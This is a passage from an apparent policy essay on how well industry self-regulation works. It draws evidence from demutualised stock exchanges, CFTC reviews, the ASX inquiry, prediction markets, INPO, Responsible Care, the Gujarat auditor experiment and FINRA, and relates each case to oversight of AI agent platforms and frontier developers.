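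In the later version of the study, the decline appeared only in countries with weak regulation. Haixin (2026) concludes in *Who Guards the Gatekeepers?* that strong, independent regulators contained the damage, and reports that the study was published in the *Review of Accounting Studies* in 2025. The pattern fits van Koten's experiments, in which self-regulators did their job when a government could see what they were doing. Agent platforms are probably more like exchanges in the weakly regulated countries, because few governments have a body that checks how well a marketplace polices its agents.

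Accounting quality is only an indirect measure of enforcement. Auditors, accounting standards and managers' bonuses also affect it, and it does not show how many companies an exchange investigated. Further tests by Huang and colleagues pointed to weaker oversight by either the exchange or the national regulator. The two are hard to separate because some governments took over supervision around the time an exchange converted. In 2000, for example, the year the London Stock Exchange converted, the UK's Financial Services Authority took over its role of approving listings.

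Some of the measures are also ambiguous. In the earlier version, Huang and colleagues treated very large losses as a possible sign of manipulation, because managers can exaggerate one bad year to make the next few look better. But a large loss can also mean that a company admitted bad news promptly. Trading suspensions became less common after conversion, which could mean that exchanges were more lenient or that companies gave them fewer reasons to act. Since the accounts were getting worse, leniency seems more likely. The results also changed when the researchers left out certain exchanges, so some exchanges may have maintained their standards.

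Trading became easier. The earlier version found smaller gaps between buying and selling prices, more trading and fewer days on which a share did not trade. *Stock exchange governance and stock liquidity* (Boussetta, 2022) also found that shares became easier to trade after conversion, especially in developed countries, and *Has stock exchange demutualization improved market quality?* (Abukari and Otchere, 2020) reached a similar conclusion. Huang and colleagues think the likely cause was better technology or other changes in how exchanges operated, since companies' accounts had not become more reliable. This is what one would expect if profit mainly improves what customers can see, because traders notice the cost of a trade immediately but may not discover for years that a company's accounts were misleading.

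An exchange would lose little in fees by expelling a company with bad accounts. *The Political Economy of Global Stock Exchange Competition*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that listing fees make up only 3% of income at the London Stock Exchange's parent company and about 10% at the NYSE. But a popular company also brings in trading and market data sales, so the exchange may lose far more than the listing fee. London relaxed its rules on deals between companies and their insiders to attract the oil company Saudi Aramco, which did not list there. Meta was similarly lenient with its biggest advertisers.

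None of this evidence directly tests Reiffen and Robe's prediction, which was about brokers who cheat their customers. An exchange could supervise brokers well and listed companies badly, because brokers' customers decide where to send their orders, while a company's shareholders have much less say in where it lists.

### Reviews of the Chicago exchanges

The best direct evidence about how exchanges police traders comes from the CFTC, which periodically reviews how US futures exchanges enforce their rules. In 1995, when members still owned the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, the CFTC's *Rule Enforcement Review* found the exchange's trading surveillance and disciplinary programme adequate, though the agency wanted stricter enforcement of some record-keeping rules.

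The Chicago Mercantile Exchange became a for-profit company in 2000. By the end of 2008 its parent, CME Group, also owned the Chicago Board of Trade and two New York exchanges, NYMEX and COMEX. In a review of the two Chicago exchanges covering November 2010 to October 2011, the CFTC criticised how they handled limits on the size of speculative bets. A grain company that needs a large futures position to protect itself against price changes can get an exemption from these limits. The CFTC told the exchanges to stop granting exemptions retroactively to traders who had applied too late, and to treat those cases as violations, according to Katten's *CFTC Releases Rule Enforcement Review*. Granting an exemption afterwards can let an exchange avoid punishing a large customer, even if the customer's reason for the trade was genuine.

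Three years later the CFTC (2014) found that the four exchanges were generally compliant but had too few enforcement staff to prosecute possible violations promptly. They had failed to close within a year more than half of the 132 disciplinary cases the CFTC examined, according to MLex's *CME Group exchanges not promptly prosecuting possible rule breaches, CFTC says* (2014). NYMEX and COMEX also took too long to complete investigations. The CFTC told the Chicago exchanges to make their minimum fine for bad electronic trading records large enough to deter repeat offenders.

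CME Group could easily have afforded more staff. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's parent was already worth $12.7 billion at the end of 2005, more than any other listed exchange for which IOSCO gave a value at that date. Its understaffing is some of the best evidence that a profitable exchange will spend too little on enforcement unless someone checks. The problem seems to have been fixable. After its next review of discipline at the four exchanges, the CFTC (2017) described the enforcement staff as experienced and the programme as generally adequate. Its five recommendations were about documentation, warning letters and monitoring suspensions.

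These reviews do not establish that conversion made enforcement worse. By 2014 the CFTC was applying more detailed rules than it had in 1995, and most trading had become electronic. The exchanges had not been strict when their members owned them, either. The Chicago Board of Trade, for example, fined nobody in the 1996 wheat case.

The CFTC also needed more staff to complete the reviews efficiently, according to an audit reported in Law360's *Slim CFTC Staffing Delays Enforcement Reviews, Report Says*.

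### Why counting penalties is misleading

CME Group also publishes a notice each time it disciplines someone. It issued 846 notices between 2018 and 2024, according to Cornerstone Research's *CME Group Disciplinary Notices Held Steady in 2024* (2025). The annual number fell by 57% from 2019 to 2022, rose by 84% in 2023 and then stayed about the same, with 122 in 2024. If there were about 122 in 2023, there were roughly 154 in 2019 and 66 in 2022.

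The fall in notices could mean that traders behaved better or that CME caught a smaller share of violations. Suppose that in 2019 traders broke the rules 1,540 times and CME punished 10% of the violations. The 66 notices in 2022 could then reflect 660 violations punished at the same rate, or 1,540 violations punished at a rate of about 4%. Cases can also be slow, so a notice in one year may concern something a trader did several years earlier.

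To tell these explanations apart, a regulator would need an independent estimate of how often traders break the rules. It could thoroughly investigate a random sample of trades and check how many of the violations the exchange had already found.

Penalties against the exchanges themselves are just as hard to interpret. The SEC did not impose a financial penalty on an exchange until 2012, when the NYSE paid $5 million for sending prices to some paying subscribers before sending them to the public feed. The Chicago Board Options Exchange (CBOE) paid $6 million in 2013, and two exchanges run by Direct Edge paid $14 million in 2015. By then nearly all the large US exchanges were for-profit companies, but the SEC had also become stricter, so the profit motive may not explain the penalties. In 2005 the SEC had imposed no fine on the member-owned NYSE for failing to police its specialists.

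The details of the cases also do not clearly show that profit was the cause. CBOE's staff did not properly understand a rule about delivering shares after short sales, in which a trader sells borrowed shares. In 2009 they investigated a complaint about a brokerage firm and closed the case, and CBOE later helped the firm write its defence to the SEC. CBOE's members still owned it when it closed the case, because it did not become a for-profit company until 2010. Direct Edge gave some traders, including high-frequency trading firms, more information than others about how certain types of order worked. It was a for-profit company, but trading firms owned much of it, so it had some of the same conflicts of interest as a member-owned exchange.

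### Separating enforcement from the business

Most regulators responded to conversion by trying to protect an exchange's enforcement staff from the rest of the company. Many required independent directors. Several exchanges, including the Bourse de Montréal, created separate regulatory divisions. The Bourse's division reported to an independent committee of the board. Fleckner wanted to go further by having the regulatory arm of a US exchange report to the SEC instead of the exchange's board. This would have made it harder for executives to stop an awkward investigation, though they might still have controlled the budget.

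CFTC rules bar a futures exchange's members, and anyone else with a conflict of interest, from its enforcement staff. The exchange must also review the size and workload of that staff every year, according to a copy of the rules published by CustomsMobile. The ban addresses the old problem of brokers judging one another. The annual review matters because the ban does less to restrain an executive who wants to cut costs.

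An exchange that keeps the fines it collects has a reason to investigate, but also a reason to keep fining a rich offender it ought to expel. If a trader pays $200,000 a year in fees and $100,000 in fines, expelling him costs the exchange $300,000 a year. Meta's penalty bids had a similar effect. When the NYSE became a for-profit company, its new rules barred it from using regulatory fines for commercial purposes or passing them to its parent company. This removes the temptation to fine people for profit, but the exchange still loses a trader's fees if it expels him.

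Some exchanges pay an outside body to do the policing. In 2010 the NYSE handed most of its market surveillance to FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, and took much of the work back in 2016. CBOE's futures exchange hired the National Futures Association. The CFTC found the investigations there thorough but found deficiencies in the exchange's own compliance department, according to Mondaq's *CFTC OKs CBOE Futures Trade Practice Surveillance Program*. A contractor that works for several exchanges can spot a scheme spread across them more easily than any single exchange can. It also has no direct interest in the trading fees. But the exchange is its customer and can renegotiate the contract, so a government regulator still needs to check the results.

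### ASX's profits and its ageing systems

ASX has tried more of these arrangements than most exchanges. It became a for-profit company in 1998, and in 2006 it announced plans to move its market supervision into a separate subsidiary with its own board. In August 2010 the Australian government transferred trading supervision, including real-time surveillance, to its own regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC). The government said that a single supervisor would make enforcement simpler and prepare the country for competition between exchanges. If ASX had policed brokers across the whole market, it would have had power over its rivals' customers.

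The transfer was therefore not a finding that ASX had policed badly. ASX still checks whether listed companies follow its listing rules and whether brokers and other participants follow its operating rules.

In June 2025, ASIC appointed a panel to investigate repeated failures at ASX. These included a full-day shutdown of the share market in November 2020 and the abandoned replacement of CHESS, the system that settles share trades. The panel's report, *Inquiry into ASX Group* (Whitfield, Holman and Debelle, 2026), concluded that over many years ASX had put short-term financial results ahead of investment in its systems and staff.

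The comparison is between ASX and seven exchange groups in Asia, Europe and Canada. The figures for spending and profit margins cover the financial years 2010 to 2025.

| Measure | ASX | Other exchange groups |
|---|---|---|
| Operating costs as a share of revenue | 23–38% | 40–46% on average |
| Profit margin before interest and tax | Close to or above 60% | Three-quarters of the group had lower margins |
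| Share of profit paid out as dividends, 2021–2025 | 95% | Not given |

ASX's debt settlement system earned A$79.5 million in the 2025 financial year, which was 7% of the company's revenue, so total revenue was about A$1.1 billion. Cutting costs by an amount equal to 1% of revenue was therefore worth about A$11 million a year before tax.

Meanwhile, ASX's technology aged. In November 2022 an internal assessment rated almost 40% of 46 critical systems as riskier than the board was willing to accept. A board committee learned in May 2020 that the system for clearing futures was old, but ASX does not plan to replace it until the 2027 financial year. An internal audit in 2024 found that a lack of funding and prioritisation was a main cause of such problems. Executives' bonuses depended partly on short-term financial results, which the panel thought had contributed to the low spending.

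Most of this evidence is about reliability, and there is less on enforcement. Several people told the panel they worried that the teams supervising listed companies and brokers might not have enough staff, expertise and computer systems. The panel did not measure how many violations those teams missed. Still, a company that underfunds the systems its whole business depends on is unlikely to spend generously on a compliance department that brings in no revenue.

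An episode at ASX also shows how little separate boards can achieve. ASX's clearing and settlement companies have their own boards, but until 2026 several of their directors also sat on the parent company's board. In late 2024 ASX's management began planning job cuts and outsourcing. Over the next few months the parent board received regular updates, while the subsidiary boards received only one procedural update. They got a detailed paper on 7 May 2025, five days before ASX began consulting the affected staff. At a meeting the day after they got the paper, some directors challenged the risk analysis, and management answered with signed statements that the cuts would leave enough resources. A safety or enforcement team at an AI company could have a similar problem if it learned about a product launch only a few days beforehand.

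The case for blaming profit is weaker than it first appears, because nearly all the exchange groups compared with ASX are also listed companies seeking profit, and they spent a larger share of their revenue on running their businesses. Whitfield and colleagues suggest that ASX had fewer constraints. It handled 81.5% of Australian share trading by value in the last quarter of 2025 and had little or no competition in much of its other business. Its rivals in share trading rely on it to clear and settle their trades. It also had no major government shareholder, unlike some exchanges in Asia. ASX did not clearly have an unusual number of outages, though the panel warned that international data are limited.

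Outside scrutiny did not prevent the problem. ASX had been the subject of more than 120 reports on its governance, culture and risk management since January 2020, and the panel said they had overwhelmed the company. ASX tended to fix the specific faults each report identified but not their underlying causes. The panel also criticised the regulators' approach to supervision.

ASIC then tried a financial incentive. ASX agreed to add A$150 million to its capital by June 2027 and hold it until it completes the agreed reforms to ASIC's satisfaction, according to ASIC (2026). ASX cut its interim dividend from 85% to 75% of underlying profit to help meet the requirement. ASX still owns this money, which it would not if it had paid a fine. But if shareholders could earn 8% elsewhere, locking up A$150 million costs them about A$12 million a year until ASX finishes. That gives them a reason to want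 the work done quickly, but ASX would save almost as much each year by cutting its spending by one percentage point of revenue.

ASX accepted the criticism. Its chair, David Clarke, called the report "tough reading" and said the company's culture had become defensive, according to Mondo Visione. In February 2026 the last directors who also sat on the parent board left the clearing and settlement boards.

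### Prediction markets

Kalshi and Polymarket started as for-profit companies and have never been member-owned. People use them to trade event contracts, which typically pay $1 if something happens, such as a candidate winning an election, and nothing if it does not. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a CFTC-registered exchange that offers these contracts must follow federal commodities law and CFTC rules. The exchange's duties therefore include monitoring trades, employing enough enforcement staff and disciplining traders who break its rules. Kalshi has been registered since 2020. Polymarket paid $1.4 million in 2022 to settle CFTC charges that it had operated without registering, and later bought a registered exchange.

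Insider trading is a particular problem for these markets because many contracts depend on outcomes that a few people already know or can control. In one case, a federal teleprompter operator appears to have made about $90,000 from trades on the president's speeches. Kalshi said it was working with the CFTC on the case, according to Law360's *Kalshi Says Gov't Employee Traded On Trump Speeches*.

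Suppose the operator paid 40 cents for each contract. Making $90,000 would take 150,000 winning contracts. At an assumed fee of 1.5 cents per contract, Kalshi would earn $2,250 from the operator, while the people on the other side lost $90,000. If 1,800 people shared that loss, each would lose an average of $50, and few would suspect anything. But if 50 people found out and stopped trading, and each had been paying $50 a year in fees, Kalshi would lose more in a year than it earned from the operator. So Kalshi has a financial reason to stop insiders if its customers hear about them. Publicly catching an insider may also win customers' trust, though it reminds them of the risk.

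Some of the victims are not customers of the platform. An employee of the accounting firm KPMG reportedly faces charges over Polymarket bets on the firm's audit clients (Tupikova, 2026, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*). If the employee used confidential information, the bets harmed clients that may never have used Polymarket. Such clients could not punish the platform by leaving, although they could dismiss KPMG.

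Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that transparent trading helps expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). He has a point, because an exchange with full trading records can easily find someone who makes large, well-timed bets. But to tell whether that person is an insider, it also needs to know who they are and what they knew. An insider who bets small amounts or uses a friend's account would be much harder to catch, and nobody outside the companies seems to know how many insiders do this.

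Fear of new laws is probably another reason for the recent enforcement. In June, ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reported that the companies were trying to curb insider trading while they faced pressure from Congress. Hong's *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading* (2026) reported that by August Kalshi was trying to prove that it was policing insiders. It also reported that the Trump family was looking to expand its presence in prediction markets. The family's involvement could make it harder for the public to trust the CFTC as an independent check, since the president nominates its commissioners.

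Some prediction markets also have conflicts of interest similar to those of member-owned exchanges. Yang reports in *Why Regulators Are Scrutinizing Prediction Markets' Trading Arms* that regulators are scrutinising several that have their own trading arms. An exchange whose affiliate trades against customers can profit from their losses, and it must also police that affiliate. This is close to what Fleckner feared, and it makes the exchange harder to trust even if the affiliate does nothing wrong. An agent marketplace that also sells its own agents would have a similar conflict.

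The CFTC has also told prediction markets to display clear prices for event contracts and not to make them look like gambling odds, according to Law360's *CFTC Warns Gambling-Style Prices Mislead Contracts Traders*. An exchange that earns more when people trade more has little reason to make that change on its own.

### The missing comparison

Reiffen and Robe's prediction was about how often brokers cheat customers, but nobody seems to have measured this on the same exchange before and after it became a for-profit company. The evidence of weaker enforcement is strongest for enforcement against listed companies in countries with weak regulators. The evidence on enforcement against traders is mixed. The Chicago exchanges were short of enforcement staff in 2014 but generally complied with the rules, and they had improved by 2017.

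Even if cheating measurably fell after exchanges became for-profit companies, it would be hard to attribute the fall to the change in ownership, because many exchanges replaced their trading floors with computers around the same time. An electronic system records each price automatically, which made it much harder for brokers to report false prices, whoever owned the exchange. Computers also made other abuses easier, such as spoofing, in which a trader tries to move the price by placing orders he intends to cancel. In 2014 the CFTC was still urging NYMEX and COMEX to get better at detecting spoofing.

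A better study would compare exchanges that adopted electronic trading at about the same time but became for-profit companies in different years. It would apply the same detection software to trading records from before and after each conversion. Exchanges hold many of these records, but they have little reason to publish an analysis that might show how much misconduct they missed.

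## Industry self-regulation in nuclear power and chemicals

A nuclear plant or chemical factory can seriously harm neighbours who buy nothing from it and so can't take their business elsewhere, as an investor who distrusts an exchange can. Both industries still chose to police themselves after disasters. Nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Chemical companies launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. INPO inspected its members' plants and worked alongside a regulator that could shut them down, whereas Responsible Care began with no outside inspections and, in practice, no penalties.

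### How INPO works

President Jimmy Carter's panel on the Three Mile Island accident recommended that the industry create a body like INPO (Claims Journal, 2010). INPO's members elect its board, which at one point consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of electricity companies, according to papers of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator. A council of 9 to 15 outsiders advises the board, as the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* explains, but does not control it. The companies therefore choose who runs the body that inspects them, much as brokers did at a mutual exchange.

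INPO accredits training programmes, analyses accidents and sends experts to help plants, but its plant evaluations come closest to enforcement. A team watches people at work and compares its findings with those from earlier visits. INPO then presents the results to the company's chief executive and gives the plant an overall rating. In the 1980s the lowest rating was 5, and the operator of a plant with a poor rating could expect INPO to return early and make extra visits to check progress.

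INPO's ratings are confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a chief executive whose company lags behind the rest will feel embarrassed even in a closed meeting. Insurers can also see INPO's findings. In 1984, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) required Philadelphia Electric, as a condition of cover, to direct INPO to send NEIL every evaluation of the company's reactors. An insurer with those reports could charge a badly run plant more or refuse to cover it, though it is unclear whether NEIL ever did either to Philadelphia Electric.

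Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. According to King and Lenox, Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. They also note that INPO was helped by conditions in the industry, which had few companies and regulation that limited competition between them, and by the NRC, which stood behind it as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

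### The Peach Bottom shutdown

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which had two working reactors, was a test of whether INPO would act against a member. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the plant's history in a confidential letter to a committee of the company's board. Philadelphia Electric passed the letter on to the NRC (Austin 1988).

INPO told the company's leaders in early 1985 that Peach Bottom was getting worse. A year later it gave the plant a rating of 5, and Pate told the chief executive that standards there were "unacceptably low". Management reacted defensively, so Pate wrote again and later met the top two executives in private. In October 1986 INPO found some improvement and changed the rating to 4, which is one step better. The NRC had noticed similar problems, and in June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 after a series of errors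 by operators, whom it described as generally complacent.

Neither body discovered the worst of the operators' misconduct. In late 1986 the company brought in six engineers from General Electric to make the control room more professional. When their complaints to management about the operators' conduct had no effect, the engineers went to the NRC. The NRC confirmed that operators had slept on duty and had at times left the control room area unattended (Stello, 1988, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*). The NRC ordered the reactors to shut down on 31 March 1987. Its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) also faulted managers for failing to identify and correct the problem. In the company's interviews, staff described video games, rubber band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

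INPO became much tougher after the shutdown. In August 1987 Pate warned a committee of the board that the company's approach to running nuclear plants was unlikely to change. In September INPO cut the rating back to 5. When the company refused to show INPO its interviews, Pate insisted until it gave way. In his January letter, he complained that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at head office appeared to have faced consequences. He asked the company to send copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC. By the end of January, the company had hired 29 outsiders for its new nuclear organisation.

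INPO was therefore willing to confront a member, but it did so most forcefully after the NRC had closed the plant. For more than two years before the shutdown, it relied mainly on persuading the executives it later blamed. King and Lenox write that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC then ordered a shutdown. Peach Bottom does not fit that account, because Pate's letter came nine months after the NRC ordered the plant closed.

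The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The total cost was 1,250 times the 1986 fine. Both reactors stayed shut for more than two years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*. INPO had no penalty of its own on a comparable scale.

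### Whether secrecy helps

The usual argument for confidential ratings is that managers speak more freely to an inspector who will not publish what they say, and that the inspector can be blunter with them. In his letter, Pate called the breakdown at Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", which he might have softened in a public report.

But secrecy also protected the executives. People who lived near Peach Bottom did not know that INPO had put the plant in its lowest category, so they could not use the rating to press for action. Confidentiality did not make the company candid either. Pate concluded that its managers had played down the operators' conduct to INPO, which learned how bad it was only by reading the interviews.

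INPO could have sent every rating to the NRC while keeping them from the public. This would have made it harder for Philadelphia Electric to wait out a bad rating, but utilities might also have told INPO less. Despite the secrecy, the NRC had its own evidence of poor management, yet it let the plant run for months.

Secrecy also makes INPO difficult to evaluate. Outsiders cannot check whether plants with poor ratings went on to have more accidents, and no comparable group of US nuclear companies stayed out of INPO, so Rees's favourable judgement may be right but is hard to test. In 2010 the White House commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered recommending a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would supplement strong federal regulation, not replace it.

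### Responsible Care without outside checks

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls also found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public or the government considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

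The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, required its members to join Responsible Care and adopt its ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no target, so King and Lenox thought a company might comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the report. When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for noncompliance.

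King and Lenox tested the programme with data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. US law requires larger plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals. The researchers weighted each chemical by its danger, counting one pound of the most toxic substances as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated what a typical plant of the same size and type would release, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that amount.

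Companies that joined tended to be large, well known and more polluting than others in their sector. They then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while the rest of the industry did. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test had little statistical power because few companies joined or left after 1990. The study is good evidence against a large benefit, but weaker evidence that the programme did harm.

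Companies with stubborn pollution problems may join a self-regulation program to get help, which would make membership look harmful even if it had no effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias in a study of 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, but it would not directly change pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

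Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership cancelled out roughly three and a half years of that decline. This result assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it much cheaper for the company to clean up its others. The earlier version of the paper, which covered fewer plants, found an increase in only some tests, where air pollution per worker rose by 7–9%. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that members cut their pollution more than other companies did.

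King and Lenox suggest two ways membership could make things worse. A member that has an accident can say that it followed the industry's accepted practices. Outsiders who cannot tell careful members from careless ones will also put less pressure on the careless.

The early results for accidents were much better than those for pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%, though another method estimated only 0.66 per 100. A likely reason for the contrast with pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. A programme that spreads good advice can help companies do what already benefits them, but it gives them little reason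 to spend money protecting others.

### After outside certification

The association first tried peer review. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), from 1996 people from other chemical companies reviewed how members carried out the programme, but did not check whether members obeyed the law. Two years later, a campaign group asked plants for information that Responsible Care required them to share, and only a quarter were willing and able to provide it. The association approved certification by outsiders in 2002 and made it compulsory from 2005, with renewal every three years.

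Third-party certification seems to have changed little in Responsible Care. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. A small benefit is still possible, and some companies may have improved before 2005 because they knew certification was coming. But the results cast doubt on the more hopeful account in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. In it, King cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

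The certifiers may have been checking the wrong thing. They certify management practices, and the original codes set no emissions targets, so a plant could have good procedures on paper while its pollution rose. The certifiers may also lack independence. One of the two certificates members can choose builds on ISO 14001, an international environmental standard. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) lists ISO 14001 among the systems in which a company chooses and pays its own auditor.

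### Changing who pays the auditor

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when a company no longer chooses its auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but travel and sampling cost about 26,000 by one of the researchers' estimates. An auditor would therefore lose about 2,000 rupees by doing the work properly, but could keep almost the whole fee by inventing the readings.

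The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half for a new system and left the rest to hire their own auditors. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
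- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. The new system reduced false reports by about 80%, which would leave roughly 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using better auditors.

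The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary between plants. If readings followed a bell curve, that would move an average plant from the 50th percentile of pollution to about the 42nd. The dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they cannot say which mattered most. Higher pay alone would probably not have been enough, since an auditor could have taken the 45,000 rupees and still invented the readings. The repeat visits made that risky. The higher fee added about 21,000 rupees, or $420, per audit, not counting the cost of the visits. The same approach could apply to private certifiers for AI, although an agent's behaviour is harder to measure than chimney emissions.

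### When companies keep their promises

The US government also offers lower penalties to companies that look for their own environmental violations and report them. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined which industrial facilities kept their promises to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a history of breaking the rules were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement.

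This seems to conflict with van Koten's experiments, in which self-regulators worked harder when the government could step in. But a company under direct threat may promise anything to escape the threat, while regular inspections make it harder to break the promise.

Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* found that facilities that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution, and that regulators then watched them less closely. The evidence for both effects was strong at facilities with clean records, but there was none at facilities with worse ones. Self-policing therefore seems to work best at the facilities that need it least. An agent platform might reasonably let an established developer report its own failures, but it would be unwise to offer the same terms to an operator it had already banned.

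### Conditions for credible self-regulation

These cases suggest four conditions that might make self-regulation credible, but the evidence for some is much better than for others.

| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care | Gujarat reform | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member's failure damages the others | Yes | Yes | Not a factor | Weak |
| Power to inspect and punish | Strong inspections, weak penalties | Neither at first, certification from 2005 | Both, with the regulator's help | Moderate |
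| A regulator ready to step in | Yes | Not to enforce the codes | Yes | Fairly strong |
| Inspector's pay does not depend on the result | Mostly | Doubtful | Yes | Strong, but from one experiment |

Shared damage helps explain why an industry sets up a programme, but not whether the programme works. Chemical companies shared a bad reputation, but members of their programme, Responsible Care, polluted at least as much as other companies. King and Lenox note that a trade association can protect a shared reputation by changing public opinion instead of reducing pollution. Fishermen who share a fishery do not have that option, because publicity cannot restore fish stocks.

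Inspection and punishment seem to depend on each other. INPO's inspectors found serious problems at Peach Bottom more than two years before the shutdown, but they could not make the company fix them. Responsible Care added outside certification without any measurable improvement. No study here tests a self-regulatory body that imposes heavy penalties of its own, so support for this condition is only moderate.

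Evidence from several settings supports having a strong regulator. At Peach Bottom, the NRC shut the reactors after years of private warnings had failed. In Gujarat, honest audits were useful because the regulator could punish the plants they exposed. Short and Toffel found that companies kept their promises more often under close surveillance. The evidence lacks a case like INPO without a regulator behind it, which would show how much INPO achieved by itself.

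The Gujarat experiment provides the most rigorous evidence for independent payment, because chance decided which plants got the new system. But it tested independent payment only in combination with random assignment of auditors and repeat visits, in one state, for two years. INPO was partly independent of the utilities it inspected, since no single utility could replace it with a more lenient inspector. But the utilities as a group elected its board, so they could have made it more lenient towards all of them.

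## Proposals for a self-regulatory body for AI

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations could inspect its members but could not impose heavy penalties itself. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers in the United States, can fine its members and ban them from the business. Several 2026 proposals to regulate AI were based on FINRA. Most cover the developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, and would do little about a marketplace that lists a dishonest agent.

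### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private self-regulatory organization (SRO). Firms that trade securities for customers must still join it, whereas companies can choose which stock exchange to list on, as Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. By its own count, FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered people. Its $1.3 billion budget comes from industry fees and is almost as large as that of the SEC, the government agency that supervises it.

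FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). A public governor may not have a significant business relationship with a member firm. The SEC required public seats in response to a scandal in the early 1990s, when FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, failed to investigate Nasdaq's dealers.

FINRA writes rules on matters such as how brokers treat customers, supervise staff and keep records. A major rule change needs the SEC's approval after public comment, a process that often takes a few months. A minor one takes effect immediately, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. FINRA also inspects firms and investigates suspected violations. It can fine, suspend or permanently bar a firm, or order it to repay customers. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

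### Whether FINRA removes bad brokers

These powers have not kept people with bad records out of the industry. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) covers US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit more. Roughly half of advisers kept their jobs after misconduct, and 44% of those who lost them found another job in the industry within a year.

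Some of these advisers may have done nothing wrong, because the researchers counted complaints that firms settled by paying the customer. The researchers could do the study only because FINRA publishes advisers' disciplinary histories. No agent platform seems to publish similar records about the operators it has banned.

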